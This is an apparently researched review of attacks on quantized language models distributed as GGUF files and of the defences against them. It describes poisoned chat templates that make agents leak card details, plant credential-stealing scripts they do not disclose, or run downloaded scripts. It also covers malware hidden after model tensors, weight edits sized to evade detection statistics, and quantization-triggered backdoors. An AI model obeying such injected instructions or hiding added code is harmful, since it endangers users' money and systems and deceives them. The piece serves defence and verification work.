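Existing protections for agents target malicious instructions in emails or web pages. One common approach marks this content as untrusted, but on the second benchmark it lowered Mistral-8B's rate only from 83.0% to 78.7%. The poisoned instruction is not in that content, because the template inserts it above everything else. Another defense cut the rate to 36.2%, but the agent then failed every ordinary task.

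Fogel and colleagues also ran two small demonstrations with widely used agent software. A shopping agent sent its user's name, address and full card details to the researchers' server in all four triggered runs, then completed the purchase normally. The card and the shop were fake. A coding agent, asked to make a web application "production ready", added a script that stole login data from anyone who opened the application. The agent did not mention the script in its explanation.

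### How the platforms responded

Fogel and colleagues uploaded several poisoned GGUF files to Hugging Face and later removed them. They recorded that a security scan of one file, a copy of Phi-4, finished with no warnings.

Pillar Security had reported the problem to Hugging Face on 6 June 2025. A week later, Hugging Face replied that it considered this a matter of how its site displays templates, not a vulnerability. It planned no immediate change but said it would consider the issue in later designs. LM Studio learned of the problem on 20 June and replied the same day that users are responsible for choosing models they trust.

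Expecting users to check templates seems unrealistic when the page may show them a different template from the one they download. A platform is better placed to check them. In April 2026, the roughly 180,000 GGUF repositories on the hub contained only 3,130 distinct templates, few enough for a small team to read. In *From Discovery to Large Scale Validation*, Pillar Security notes that anyone who reads a poisoned template can spot the added logic, and that the obstacle is that people don't yet treat templates as code that matters for security.

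### Flaws in the programs that read the files

A poisoned template works without a software bug, since it only gives the model instructions. A flaw in the program that reads the file can be worse, because it may let the file's author run code on the user's computer.

In 2024, Patrick Peng found that llama-cpp-python, a package for using llama.cpp from Python, ran templates without restricting what they could do. A malicious template could start other programs when the user loaded the model. The developers fixed this flaw in version 0.2.72. llama.cpp itself runs templates in a restricted engine with no access to Python, so this type of attack doesn't work there.

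Attack files can remain available after the flaws they target are fixed. *Canary*, an anonymous audit of GGUF models on Hugging Face, lists 24 dangerous templates among more than 130,000. Twenty contain code meant to run in a vulnerable program, and four change the model's behavior without running any code. One of the four inserts a link in the answer and tells the model not to mention the hidden instructions. The model's name begins with "test", so this may have been an experiment. The audit describes its findings as risk indicators, not proof of malice.

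New flaws continue to appear in model-loading software. In October 2026, Fogel reported arbitrary code execution in Unsloth's model loader.

### The scan of November 2026

On 26 November 2026, Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, and published the results the next day. Of the repositories scanned, 226,310 held GGUF files (Faisal, 2026, *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*). Düzgün looked for poisoned templates and for data after the last tensor, without running any models. Five repositories from two accounts were malicious, about one in 45,000 of those with GGUF files. Together they had 2,428 downloads.

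| Account | Repositories | Downloads by 27 November | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mir2k | 2 | 1,946 | A hidden Windows program and a template that gets the user to start it |
| timdedid | 3 | 482 | A template that tells an agent to download and run a script |

On 22 November, a new account called Mir2k created 14 repositories, 12 of them empty and named after models that people were expecting, such as "Qwen4-27B". Over the next two days, it uploaded two working models, both advertised as uncensored. Each file contained a program of about 11 megabytes after the last tensor, but the templates were clean at that point.

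On 26 November, the account replaced both templates with versions containing an instruction for the model to begin every answer with a command. If the user ran the command, it would extract the program hidden in the model file and start it. Loading the model or chatting with it was harmless. Files downloaded earlier contained the program but not this instruction.

The program gives the attacker remote control of the computer. It can steal passwords saved in browsers, target cryptocurrency wallets, record keystrokes, the screen and the webcam, and mine cryptocurrency when the computer is idle, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). Antivirus programs did not flag the model files. In one file, the attacker had compressed the program, which removed the patterns that antivirus software looks for. In the other, the attacker had added half a megabyte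 of filler after the program, enough to mislead a scanner that reads only the end of a file. Hugging Face's own virus scan covers only files under 2 gigabytes, according to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026). One of the two models has 9 billion parameters, and a model of that size exceeds the limit even at 2 bits per weight.

The timdedid account published three identical copies of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model aimed at security workers. The phrase "What is" triggered their template, so an ordinary question could cause it to insert a false system instruction telling an agent to download and secretly run a script. The attack would work only if the model followed the instruction and the user had let the agent run commands. Düzgün could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

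All five repositories were still online on 27 November. Hugging Face had disabled them by the next day for breaching its content policy. By then, downloads had reached 2,807, according to Faisal. A copy of the timdedid model was still in Ollama's library on 29 November, with 173 downloads shown. KIberblick confirmed that its fingerprint matched that of the malicious file from Hugging Face.

The headline on Düzgün's report equates the downloads with more than 2,400 victims, but Düzgün acknowledges in the text that the download figure is not a count of people. Most of the harm also required the user to take a further step. Nobody knows how many computers the attackers infected.

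The scan covered every public repository and implicated none of the established quantizers, which is mildly reassuring. But it may have missed some poisoned templates. Fogel and colleagues warn that an attacker can disguise the trigger phrase or scatter the added logic to evade automatic checks.

Other attackers on the hub have distributed malware without using GGUF. In May 2026, HiddenLayer reported in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* that an imitation of an OpenAI release included a script for installing password-stealing software. It had more than 200,000 downloads when Hugging Face removed it. In November, the security company JFrog found 13 repositories of fake Llama models whose files contained malicious code instead of weights, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). Hugging Face disabled them the same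 day.

### Whether a quantization-conditioned backdoor is in circulation

There appears to be no public report of a quantization-conditioned backdoor in a model that people were downloading. Egashira and colleagues showed how to build one for GGUF, but only as research. The attackers caught so far used scripts, hidden programs and templates, which work the same way whether or not the model is quantized.

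A scan of templates and stray bytes can't show whether the hub contains models with backdoored weights, because such a model can have an unmodified template and nothing after the last tensor. Düzgün's result would have been the same whether the hub contained hundreds of these models or none.

The known attacks suggest that most criminals prefer simple methods. With Fogel and colleagues' tool, replacing a template takes less than a minute and requires no training, and someone who wants passwords has little reason to do anything harder. An attacker who wants to weaken other people's software or slant a model's answers has more reason to alter the weights. Victims would be less likely to notice altered weights, so the lack of reports is weak evidence that nobody has done it.

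Anyone searching the hub for such backdoors would have to run the models in 2.56 petabytes of GGUF files and compare each with its source. If a behavior appears only with a rare subject or phrase, the tester would also have to include that subject or phrase without knowing what it was.

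## Checking that a quantized file matches its stated source

An investigator can repeat the quantization and compare the result with the published file, instead of running the quantized copy and watching for bad behavior. If the weights match exactly, the quantizer changed them only by rounding. The investigator doesn't need to know the attacker's trigger or purpose, but does need an exact record of how the quantizer made the file.

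### What a hash and a signature prove

A hash function reduces a file of any size to a short fingerprint, called a hash. Changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different hash. The usual function is SHA-256, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same SHA-256 hash. If a download's hash matches the one the publisher posted, the user has the publisher's file, but the hash doesn't show how the publisher made it.

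A signature lets anyone check who signed a release and whether it has changed since. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard in which a publisher lists the hash of every file in a release and signs the list with a private key. Anyone can then verify the release with the matching public key. Nvidia signs the models in its own catalog this way. IBM's *Signature verification* explains how to check its Granite models, though IBM still calls the feature experimental.

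Hugging Face also lets users sign individual changes to a repository, but *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (Jiang, Synovic and colleagues, 2023) found signed changes in only 132 of 63,182 model repositories, or 0.21%.

Even if every developer and quantizer signed their files, the signatures wouldn't show that a 4-bit file was made from the stated full-precision weights, because the two files' hashes are unrelated even after an honest quantization. To verify the source, someone has to quantize the signed weights again and check that the result has the hash the quantizer signed.

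According to Liu and Tsai, a draft standard by Sharif includes hashes of the source weights, the quantized file and the quantization program. However, someone with a different type of computer can't work out from the program's hash how to build an equivalent program. None of the specifications Liu and Tsai examined requires the publisher to record which importance matrix was used to quantize a file.

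### Borrowing a method from software

Software distributors have a similar problem, because users run compiled programs and can't easily tell whether a program came from the published source code. Reproducible Builds' *Definitions* calls a build reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can produce a bit-for-bit identical copy. OpenSSF's *Reproducible Build* points out that when several independent parties build a program and get the same result, a copy that differs looks suspicious. In continuous tests of one release of Debian, a Linux distribution, more than 96% of the packages were reproducible.

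Re-derivation applies the same idea to quantized models. Liu and Tsai describe a quantized file *Q* as the output of a process *T*:

*Q* = *T*(*W*, *θ*, *C*, *M*; *E*)

The inputs are the full-precision weights *W*, the recipe *θ* (which quantization type each group of weights gets), the importance matrix *C* if there is one, the rest of the file *M*, such as the tokenizer and chat template, and the environment *E*. The environment covers the llama.cpp release, the compiler that built it, the processor type and the arithmetic settings. A verifier who has all five inputs should produce the same file as an honest publisher.

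### What 198 popular repositories disclose

In their census of popular GGUF repositories, Liu and Tsai checked whether each one supplied retrievable source weights, a retrievable importance matrix if the file used one, and a record of the llama.cpp release and build environment. To do this, they usually chose the repository's Q4_K_M file and downloaded only its first 8 to 16 megabytes, which contain the metadata.

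None of the 198 repositories passed, although 148 had obtainable sources and lacked only the record of release and environment. That record was missing everywhere partly because GGUF has no standard field for it, so Liu and Tsai also searched the model cards. Nineteen cards named a llama.cpp release, but none of these gave the compiler, processor type or arithmetic settings. Sixty cards mentioned hardware such as Apple's chips, but only for running the model.

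The result of 0 out of 198 measures disclosure, and some of the files can still be reproduced. A verifier can try likely environments until one gives a match. In later tests, Liu and Tsai reproduced three of the 198 representative files this way, but they did not try the method on the whole sample. For 44 of the files, including many in the Q8_0 format, they had no evidence that a missing environment record would prevent a match.

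The figure of 148 may be too high. It counts any repository whose named base model has public weights, but for a fine-tuned model those may be the weights from before the fine-tuning.

### Reproducing the published files

Liu and Tsai then tried to reproduce two files from each of four Qwen repositories, using the full-precision GGUF and importance matrix that bartowski had uploaded with them. They later added a Granite model from the same publisher.

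The table shows how many tensors matched exactly. "Card only" means the named release, the published importance matrix and llama.cpp's standard recipe. The other columns use the publisher's actual recipe. "Fusing" is a way of combining two arithmetic steps, which the ordinary ARM build did and the ordinary x86 build for recent releases did not. (x86 is the processor family in most PCs, and ARM is the one in recent Macs.)

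| Published file | Tensors | x86, card only | x86, actual recipe | ARM, fusing on | ARM, fusing off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B, Q4_K_M | 335 | 260 | 335 | 193 | 335 |
| Qwen3.5 2B, Q4_K_M | 335 | 260 | 335 | 193 | 335 |
| Qwen3.5 4B, Q4_K_M | 441 | 341 | 441 | 252 | 441 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Q4_K_M | 339 | 170 | 170 | 141 | 141 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B, Q8_0 | 335 | 299 | 335 | 334 | 334 |
| Qwen3.5 2B, Q8_0 | 335 | 299 | 335 | 334 | 334 |
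| Qwen3.5 4B, Q8_0 | 441 | 393 | 441 | 441 | 441 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Q8_0 | 339 | 339 | 339 | 339 | 339 |
| Granite 4.2 3B, Q4_K_M | 363 | 263 | 363 | – | – |
| Granite 4.2 3B, Q8_0 | 363 | 363 | 363 | – | – |

Liu and Tsai could not reproduce any Q4_K_M file from the model cards alone. With the actual recipe, seven of the eight Qwen files and both Granite files matched completely on x86. On ARM, five of the eight Qwen files matched once they turned fusing off.

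The recipes differed from the standard ones because bartowski had kept some tensors at higher precision. In the Qwen3.5 models, one group stayed at 32 bits and others got 5, 6 or 8 bits instead of 4. The label "Q4_K_M" doesn't show this. Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce all 23 quantized files that bartowski had published for the 0.8-billion-parameter model. They couldn't reproduce any of them from the label alone, but they reproduced all 23 when they used the actual recipe.

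The verifiers read the recipe from the header of the file they were checking. The check was still independent because a recipe only sets the format of each tensor, and the verifiers calculated the values themselves. A dishonest quantizer could lower the model's quality by choosing poor formats, but could not use the recipe to insert edited weights.

The two Q8_0 files that failed on ARM each differed in one tensor, and the difference was harmless. Some blocks in that tensor contain only zeros, so the program divides zero by zero and the two processors store different codes for the result. Since the scale is also zero, every code still gives a weight of zero.

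Liu and Tsai came less close to reproducing the 7-billion-parameter Q4_K_M file. The best of the six configurations they tried matched only 170 of its 339 tensors. The file was made with llama.cpp release b3772, which compiles the quantization code for the processor of the machine it is built on, so the result depends on which instructions that processor supports. For a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model quantized with the same release, four honest rebuilds gave three different results, none of which matched the published file. A mismatch by itself is therefore weak evidence of tampering.

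These repositories are favorable cases, because bartowski discloses more than most publishers. For the files that matched, the result rules out any edit to the weights between bartowski's full-precision GGUF and the quantized copy. It doesn't cover the earlier conversion from the developer's own format, when someone could also have edited the weights. Liu and Tsai tested that conversion only for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, and it matched exactly.

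The comparison covered only the tensors because llama.cpp writes the importance matrix's file path on the publisher's computer into the metadata, which changes the hash of the whole file. A complete check would also have to compare the chat template with the developer's, since someone can poison the template without changing the weights.

### Why two honest computers get different weights

Computers store fractions with a limited number of digits, so they normally round after each step of a calculation. To compute *a* × *b* + *c*, a program can round after multiplying and again after adding. Many processors can also do both steps in one instruction, called a fused multiply-add, and round only at the end.

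For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits might calculate 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02. The exact product is 1.0201. If the computer rounds the product to 1.02 before subtracting, the answer is 0. If it fuses the two steps and rounds only at the end, the answer is 0.0001. The fused result is more accurate, but a program that compares such results may make a different choice depending on which method the computer uses.

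The search for a k-quant's scale compares the errors of many candidate scales. If two candidates have almost identical errors, a difference in the last digit can determine which one is chosen. The stored scale then changes slightly, and any weight close to a rounding boundary may get a different code.

Liu and Tsai measured the effect by quantizing one 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on an ARM Mac and an x86 Linux machine with the same recent release of llama.cpp. Repeating the quantization ten times on one machine always gave identical files. The Q4_K_M, Q5_K_M and IQ4_XS files differed between the two machines, but the Q8_0 files, which involve no search for a scale, were the same. After they turned fusing off with a single compiler setting, all four types matched.

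The default ARM build gave different values to 0.22% of the weights in the Q4_K_M file. The differences were tiny, and the fusing setting did not measurably affect quality. Perplexity (lower is better) was 10.750 with fusing off and 10.744 with it on, a difference about as large as its standard error of 0.005.

An audio codec from 3GPP, the mobile network standards body, had the same problem. According to 3GPP's *Resolve #883*, version 14 of Apple's compiler began fusing these operations by default, which changed the codec's output. The developers fixed it with the same setting. A compiler update can change the result on the same machine, so recording the processor type is not enough.

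### The importance matrix has to come from the publisher

In principle, a verifier could compute the importance matrix too, since some publishers link to the text they used. Liu and Tsai tried this for the 0.8-billion-parameter model, using the same source file, text and llama.cpp release as the publisher. Their matrix had the same structure and token counts as the published one, but none of its 186 sets of importance values matched exactly.

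The values typically differed from the published ones by only about 0.005% on both ARM and x86. Turning fusing off on ARM did not change this. Small rounding differences can enter at many points while the whole model runs over a long text. Neither processor reproduced the published values exactly, so the publisher presumably used a different setup, perhaps a graphics card.

Even this small discrepancy can prevent an exact match. When Liu and Tsai quantized the model with their own matrix and kept everything else the same, 141 of the 335 tensors changed. The verifier therefore has to use the publisher's matrix, and the publisher has to identify it by its hash.

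The matrix is therefore the one input that nobody can check exactly. A hash shows which matrix the publisher used, but not whether they computed it honestly. A verifier could presumably recompute the matrix and reject a published version that differs by far more than 0.005%, which would catch one made from very different text. For k-quants, even a dishonest matrix gives the publisher only limited control over the weights.

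### What can hide among honest differences

If a verifier can't reproduce the publisher's environment, even an untampered file will differ from the verifier's copy. The verifier then has to judge whether the differences look like rounding or tampering. Liu and Tsai tested how well this works by moving weights to the next allowed value, the smallest change that editing a weight's stored code can make.

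Each change was measured as a fraction of the standard deviation (typical spread) of the weights in its tensor. The median change was 0.014 for unedited Q4_K weights and about 0.27 for the edits, roughly 20 times as large. A verifier can therefore count the weights that moved by more than 0.1 standard deviations and treat a high count as suspicious.

The number of mismatched weights that should raise suspicion depends on which environments the verifier has to allow for. The two builds on the ARM machine differed by more than 0.1 in 0.018% of weights, while a reference copy and an x86 build made for one particular processor differed by that much in as many as 0.19%. A verifier who doesn't know the publisher's environment has to accept at least the higher share. An attacker can then make randomly placed edits to almost 0.2% of the weights, about two million in the 1.5-billion-parameter model,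 without raising suspicion. If the verifier knows both environments but can't recreate the publisher's, the limit falls to about 200,000.

The published 1.5-billion-parameter file that Liu and Tsai could not reproduce differed from one of their rebuilds in 0.13% of weights by this measure. That is within the range for untampered files, so it isn't a sign of tampering, but the test can't rule tampering out.

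The count could miss a few large edits, so Liu and Tsai also checked the largest change in the model. In untampered copies, this never exceeded 2.36 standard deviations. Moving a single weight as far as its format allowed produced a change of at least 2.40.

An attacker can evade both checks by choosing carefully which weights to edit. Some blocks have such small scales that moving a weight by one step changes it by less than 0.1. About 4.7 million of the model's weights, or 0.43%, can be moved one step with this small a change, and an attacker could edit all of them undetected. These edits also affect the model least. Their total size was four to eight times smaller than that of the same number of randomly placed edits.

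However, small edits can have a large effect when they are coordinated. A language model scores each possible next token by multiplying its final internal representation by a row of weights for that token and adding up the results. An attacker who knows the representation for a given prompt can slightly change each weight in one token's row in the direction that raises its score, so that the small increases add up.

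Liu and Tsai did this using only edits below the 0.1 threshold. The edited model completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". They also made it complete a factual statement with a wrong answer. None of their statistics detected either change. A third attempt, on "two plus two equals", failed even though their calculation had predicted success.

The experiment changed the next word after a chosen prompt, a much smaller effect than making a model write insecure code across many tasks, but it changed only one row of weights. Liu and Tsai also cite Coalson and colleagues, who broke language models' safety training with at most 25 targeted bit flips. A flipped bit can change a weight a lot, so the check on the largest change might catch some of those edits. Nobody appears to have tested the statistics against rounding-guided injection, which coordinates many small changes.

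For these reasons, Liu and Tsai don't recommend relying on the statistics. A verifier who can reproduce the environment can compare hashes instead, because even the smallest edit changes the hash.

### Why checking a sample is not enough

A verifier could save work by recomputing only some of the superblocks, the groups of 256 weights in a k-quant. If an attacker has altered *m* of *N* superblocks and the verifier checks *k* at random, the chance *P* of finding at least one altered superblock lies between these limits:

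1 − e<sup>−*km*/*N*</sup> ≤ *P* ≤ *km*/*N*

A 7-billion-parameter model has about 27 million superblocks. If an attacker has altered 100 of them, checking about 810,000, or 3% of the file, gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. If the attacker has altered only one, the verifier has to check 95% of the superblocks for the same chance.

Sampling also saves less than it appears to, because the verifier needs to know that the source weights for each sampled superblock are genuine. If the developer has published only one hash for the full-precision weights, checking it means downloading all 14 gigabytes.

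### A signed record that others can check

Liu and Tsai propose that quantizers sign a manifest of everything that went into the file, including the hash of the source weights, the recipe for each tensor, the hash of the importance matrix, the llama.cpp release and build settings, and the tokenizer, template and other metadata. By signing, the quantizer would commit to a claim that other people can test.

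Independent rebuilders would repeat the quantization and publish signed reports of whether their result matched the uploaded file. The reports would go into a public log that allows additions but no deletions, so nobody could quietly remove a report of a mismatch. A user would look up the file's hash in the log instead of repeating the quantization. Similar logs already exist for signatures, and Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes how one signing system for models uses one.

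If quantizing a model in a given environment can produce only one result, a single honest person repeating the process is enough to catch a dishonest quantizer. Others can settle a disagreement by running the same steps. They would not need special hardware, because llama.cpp quantizes models on an ordinary CPU.

Some of the tools for this check exist. In July 2026, GitHub user theadamdanielsson proposed a change to llama.cpp that would turn fusing off by default in the quantization code. The proposal was still open in September. The user's account also hosts ggufpacker, a tool that records the inputs for a set of quantized files and checks that those inputs give identical results on several machines.

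Neither would make most existing files verifiable. According to ggufpacker's documentation, as Liu and Tsai report it, the tool can reproduce older Q8_0 files exactly. Most older k-quants need an additional file of corrections, and ggufpacker can't certify those as exact. Publishers would have to quantize the models again with the new setting.

Some publishers already disclose part of the conversion process. IBM, for example, converts its Granite models with public scripts on GitHub and names the llama.cpp release it uses. A manifest would also have to record the compiler settings and the importance matrix.

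GPTQ and AWQ may be harder to verify this way. People usually run these methods on graphics cards, where the order of additions can vary, and Liu and Tsai did not test either method. They suggest attestation as a fallback, in which a protected part of the processor signs a statement of which program ran on which inputs. Users would then have to trust the hardware and someone's judgment that the program was sound.

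### Estimating a model's parentage from its weights

When the publisher has disclosed too little for an exact check, other tools can estimate whether a file probably came from its stated source. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes one that compares small samples of weights and works on GGUF files without downloading them in full.

For each large tensor, modelDNA reads 32 blocks of 16,384 weights from positions that depend on the tensor's role, layer and size, so it samples corresponding tensors in two models at the same places. It converts quantized weights back to ordinary numbers and calculates the cosine similarity between the samples, which is 1 if two lists of numbers are proportional and near 0 if they are unrelated. It combines this with other measures, such as how the spread of the weights varies from layer to layer, and returns one of eight verdicts, including "quantized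 copy".

In a test on a Q4_K_M copy of Mistral 7B, modelDNA read 149 megabytes of the copy's 4.4-gigabyte file. The copy's similarity was 0.998 to the full-precision Mistral and 0.003 to an unrelated model of the same shape. On 15 models with documented histories, modelDNA identified the correct parent in all 13 cases where there was one to find and made no false matches.

Measuring the similarity between two models' weights could expose a publisher who gives a file the name of a completely different model. It could also help identify a model's parent when none is listed, as is the case for more than 60% of the models on the hub. But it can't establish that a quantizer did the conversion faithfully, because if an attacker moved 0.2% of the weights by a typical quantization step, the similarity would fall by less than 0.0001.

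The tool might also miss retraining. Bin Adil and Aamir report that different fine-tuned versions of one model typically have a similarity score of at least 0.99. Rounding Mistral to 4 bits lowered its score to 0.998, so the tool may not distinguish light retraining followed by quantization from quantization alone. The authors say only that a model's weights are "statistically consistent with derivation from" another's, and they don't claim that the tool can withstand deliberate evasion. They designed it mainly to avoid false accusations.

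*Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tests which of two related models came first by comparing both with a third model from the same family. The changes from a parent to two of its fine-tuned versions usually go in unrelated directions, but the changes from one fine-tuned version to the parent and to the other version partly overlap, because both undo the same fine-tuning. This comparison identified the parent in 95.3% of decisions across 176 language models. It helps reconstruct a family tree, but it doesn't show whether a file matches its stated source, because an altered copy of a model still belongs to the same family.

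### When the source itself is the attack

An exact match shows only that the quantizer followed the stated steps. If an attacker designed the source model to become harmful when quantized, anyone who honestly repeats those steps will get the same harmful file and report a match. Liu and Tsai exclude this case from their security claims. Attestation doesn't help either, because the quantization program ran correctly.

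Re-derivation therefore reduces the number of people a user has to trust. If a bartowski copy of a Qwen release matches after both the conversion and the quantization, the user needs to trust only Qwen, not bartowski. This is useful for copies of well-known releases but much less useful for a fine-tuned model from an unknown account, because the person who trained the source is the one most able to plant the behavior. A log full of matches could also make that model look safer than it is.

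## Testing for quantization-activated behavior and removing it

Recomputing a quantized file can't reveal that an attacker prepared the source model, so testers have to run the quantized copy and examine its answers. They can instead repair every unfamiliar model as a precaution, changing its weights or its rounding enough to disrupt anything planted there. Most published repairs work well against attacks that predate them, but only one has worked against outlier injection, in which a few very large weights make other weights round to zero.

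### Comparing a quantized copy with its source

According to Dardini and colleagues, a quantization attack succeeds under four conditions. People test the model at full precision, they quantize it only after testing, the misbehavior looks like an ordinary limitation of the model, and the usual quality scores stay within normal limits. Testing the exact file that will run removes the first two conditions. The misbehavior may still look ordinary, so the tester needs a reference, and the best one is the full-precision source model's answers to the same prompts.

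Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments*, describe a procedure for this. They designed it for adapters, but nothing in it is specific to them. The tester writes prompts with a list of acceptable answers for each, and sorts them into groups by subject or by correct answer. Both versions answer every prompt, with identical wording and no random choice of tokens. An answer that doesn't fit the required format counts as unacceptable. For each group, the tester then calculates:

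*H* = (prompts answered acceptably at full precision but unacceptably after quantization) / (all prompts in the group)

The copy fails if *H* exceeds a chosen tolerance in any group. Unlike in an ordinary accuracy score, answers that quantization happens to correct don't offset new errors.

Suppose a tester has 1,000 prompts in 50 groups of 20, and a planted behavior spoils 18 of the 20 answers in one group. Overall accuracy falls by 1.8 points, which is within the range that quantization alone can cause, but *H* is 90% in the affected group.

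The tolerance can't be too strict, because quantization breaks some answers even in an untampered copy. If it breaks 5% of them at random, allowing up to 3 broken answers in each group of 20 would fail an untampered copy more than half the time, because any of the 50 groups could exceed the limit by chance. Allowing up to 5 would fail an untampered copy less than 2% of the time and still catch the planted behavior in the example.

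Comparing a quantized copy with its source model requires a computer that can run the source model, which many people who use quantized copies lack. They could rent one for a few hours, or compare quantized copies of the same model from two publishers. Comparing two publishers' copies might expose one dishonest quantizer, but not a source model designed to misbehave once quantized.

### How many prompts are enough

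If a behavior appears on a share *p* of prompts, the chance that *n* prompts all miss it is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. In the 2024 experiments by Egashira and colleagues, the FP4 copy of Gemma-2b mentioned McDonald's in 74.7% of its answers. Three ordinary prompts would all miss that behavior only 0.253³, or about 1.6%, of the time. Rarer behaviors take many more prompts:

| Share of prompts that show the behavior | Prompts needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once |
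|---|---|
| 74.7% | 3 |
| 16% | 18 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The 16% row matches the lowest average rate of brand mentions that Seo and colleagues found when they repeated the 2024 attack on newer chat models.

A clean test result only sets an upper limit on how often the behavior appears. If none of 300 test prompts triggers it, the tester can be 95% confident that it appears on less than about 1% of similar prompts. An application that handles 10,000 similar requests a day could still misbehave on almost 100 of them.

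Seeing a behavior once is not enough to show tampering if untampered models also show it. In the GGUF experiments, an untampered Q4_K_M copy of Llama 3.1 8B wrote secure code about 70% of the time, and the attacked copy did so 20% of the time. In a sample of 30 programs, a tester would expect about 21 secure ones from the untampered copy and 6 from the attacked copy. Chance usually shifts these counts by two or three programs, so a sample of this size would be enough to distinguish the two copies.

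### What a test can miss

The 1% limit applies only to prompts like those in the test. If a planted behavior affects one subject, and one prompt in 10,000 concerns that subject, 300 random prompts have a 3% chance of including at least one such prompt. Li and colleagues' planted adapters gave wrong answers for only one class of input, such as negative financial news. Grouping test prompts by correct answer would catch this, since each possible answer has its own group. This works when there are only a few possible answers, so for tasks with many, Li and colleagues advise drawing the groups from a description of the work the model will do.

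The tester also has to recognize a bad answer, which is difficult when the answer is insecure code that works normally. Looking for any difference between the two versions' answers doesn't help much, because 4-bit copies that haven't been tampered with also produce many answers with different wording.

When the behavior depends on an input trigger, such as the phrases in the AgentQ attack on software agents, a tester who doesn't know the trigger has almost no chance of finding it. Even a three-word phrase drawn from 10,000 common words has a trillion possible forms. A tester who guesses the likely subject could find the trigger by chance, and badly built triggers sometimes activate on other inputs, but thousands of clean answers provide very little evidence about a phrase that none of the prompts contained.

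Planted behavior may leave traces in a model's activations even on ordinary prompts. *Purifying Quantization-Conditioned Backdoors via Layer-Wise Activation Correction with Distribution Approximation* (Li et al., 2024) reports that, in backdoored image classifiers, quantization shifts the activations of the neurons involved in the backdoor even on harmless pictures, though less than on pictures with the trigger. Seo and colleagues found a similar extra shift in attacked language models, but they measured it against clean versions of the same models, which a user with a suspicious download doesn't have.

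### Adding noise before quantization

The oldest repair is to add a small random number to every weight and then quantize. It works because the attacker's second round of training leaves many weights close to a rounding boundary. In the earlier example, the attacker moved two weights to 0.55 and -0.05 so that a unit fired and the model wrote secure code, but quantization rounded them to 0.30 and -0.30, which add up to 0.

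Suppose we now add a random amount between -0.10 and 0.10 to each weight, ignoring any effect on the scale. The first weight has a one-in-four chance of passing 0.60 and rounding to 0.90. The second has the same chance of passing 0 and rounding to 0.30. Either change raises the rounded sum to at least 0.60, and the unit fires again. Negative noise doesn't change either rounded weight, because both weights are far from their lower boundaries. The attacker pushed the weights toward good behavior as far as the intervals allowed, so weights that cross a boundary tend to restore that behavior. At full precision, the noise mostly cancels out.

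Egashira and colleagues tested this on the Phi-2 model that they had trained to write insecure code under LLM.int8(). The noise level is the standard deviation of the random numbers, and the other figures are percentages:

| Noise level | Secure code, full precision | Secure code, LLM.int8() | Programming problems solved, LLM.int8() | Truthful answers, LLM.int8() |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0 | 18.5 | 43.6 | 36.9 |
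| 0.0001 | 97.9 | 32.6 | 47.0 | 37.3 |
| 0.001 | 98.4 | 97.5 | 47.8 | 39.7 |
| 0.01 | 99.8 | 98.8 | 13.8 | 17.7 |

At a noise level of 0.001, the attack disappeared and the quantized copy also regained some general ability. With a tenth of that noise, most of the insecure code remained. Increasing the noise to 0.01 ruined the model, so its high security score at that level means little.

In *Mind the Gap*, Egashira and colleagues found that noise works about as well on k-quants, and that the best noise level depends more on the model than on the quantization method. Qwen2.5-3B needed a noise level of 0.001. For Llama 3.1 8B, 0.0001 was enough to restore the original level of secure code, and 0.001 did noticeable damage. They found these levels by trying several and measuring the insecure code each time. A quantizer can't do this without knowing what the attacker planted. They regard a rule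 for choosing the level in advance as important future work.

Yang, Tsai and Yu (2026), in *Quantization as a Malicious Task*, are more critical of noise. On an attacked StarCoder-1b, noise at a level of 0.001 raised the rate of secure code under NF4 from 4.7% to 63.9%, short of the full-precision model's 79.7%. They also judge noise insufficient under LLM.int8(), where the same level raised the rate from 2.7% to 48.4%. But the full-precision model for that attack reached only 49.0%, and noise can't make a quantized copy much better than its source.

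### Choosing which weights round differently

Adding noise changes every weight, although only some contribute to the attack, so later repair methods are designed to identify those. Several focus on weights near a rounding boundary because these have the largest rounding errors.

*Nearest is Not Dearest* (2024) introduced EFRAP (error-guided flipped rounding with activation preservation) for image classifiers. It rounds weights with large rounding errors to the farther of the two neighboring values, except where this would change a layer's outputs on ordinary images too much. The attack by Chen and colleagues also relies on choosing which way to round weights, to plant a trigger. The activation correction in *Purifying Quantization-Conditioned Backdoors* adjusts the quantized classifier until each layer's activations resemble those of the full-precision version.

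When Yang and colleagues tested both methods on ResNet-18 classifiers trained on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of pictures in 200 categories, the trigger's success rate fell from at least 96% to at most 7.3%. On MobileNetV2, a smaller network, one 4-bit attack still succeeded more than a third of the time, and accuracy on clean pictures fell from 32.6% to about 20%. Seo and colleagues point out that both methods assume a fixed input, whereas a language model's small errors accumulate as it generates tokens.

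Yang and colleagues' own method, QVec, works on language models too. It quantizes the model once, subtracts the original weights *W* from the rounded weights *Q*(*W*), and moves the originals the opposite way before quantizing again:

*W*′ = *W* − α(*Q*(*W*) − *W*)

With α = 0.3, the weight 0.55 in the example becomes 0.625 and rounds to 0.90, while -0.05 becomes 0.025 and rounds to 0.30. Each weight crosses the rounding boundary that the attacker had kept it below.

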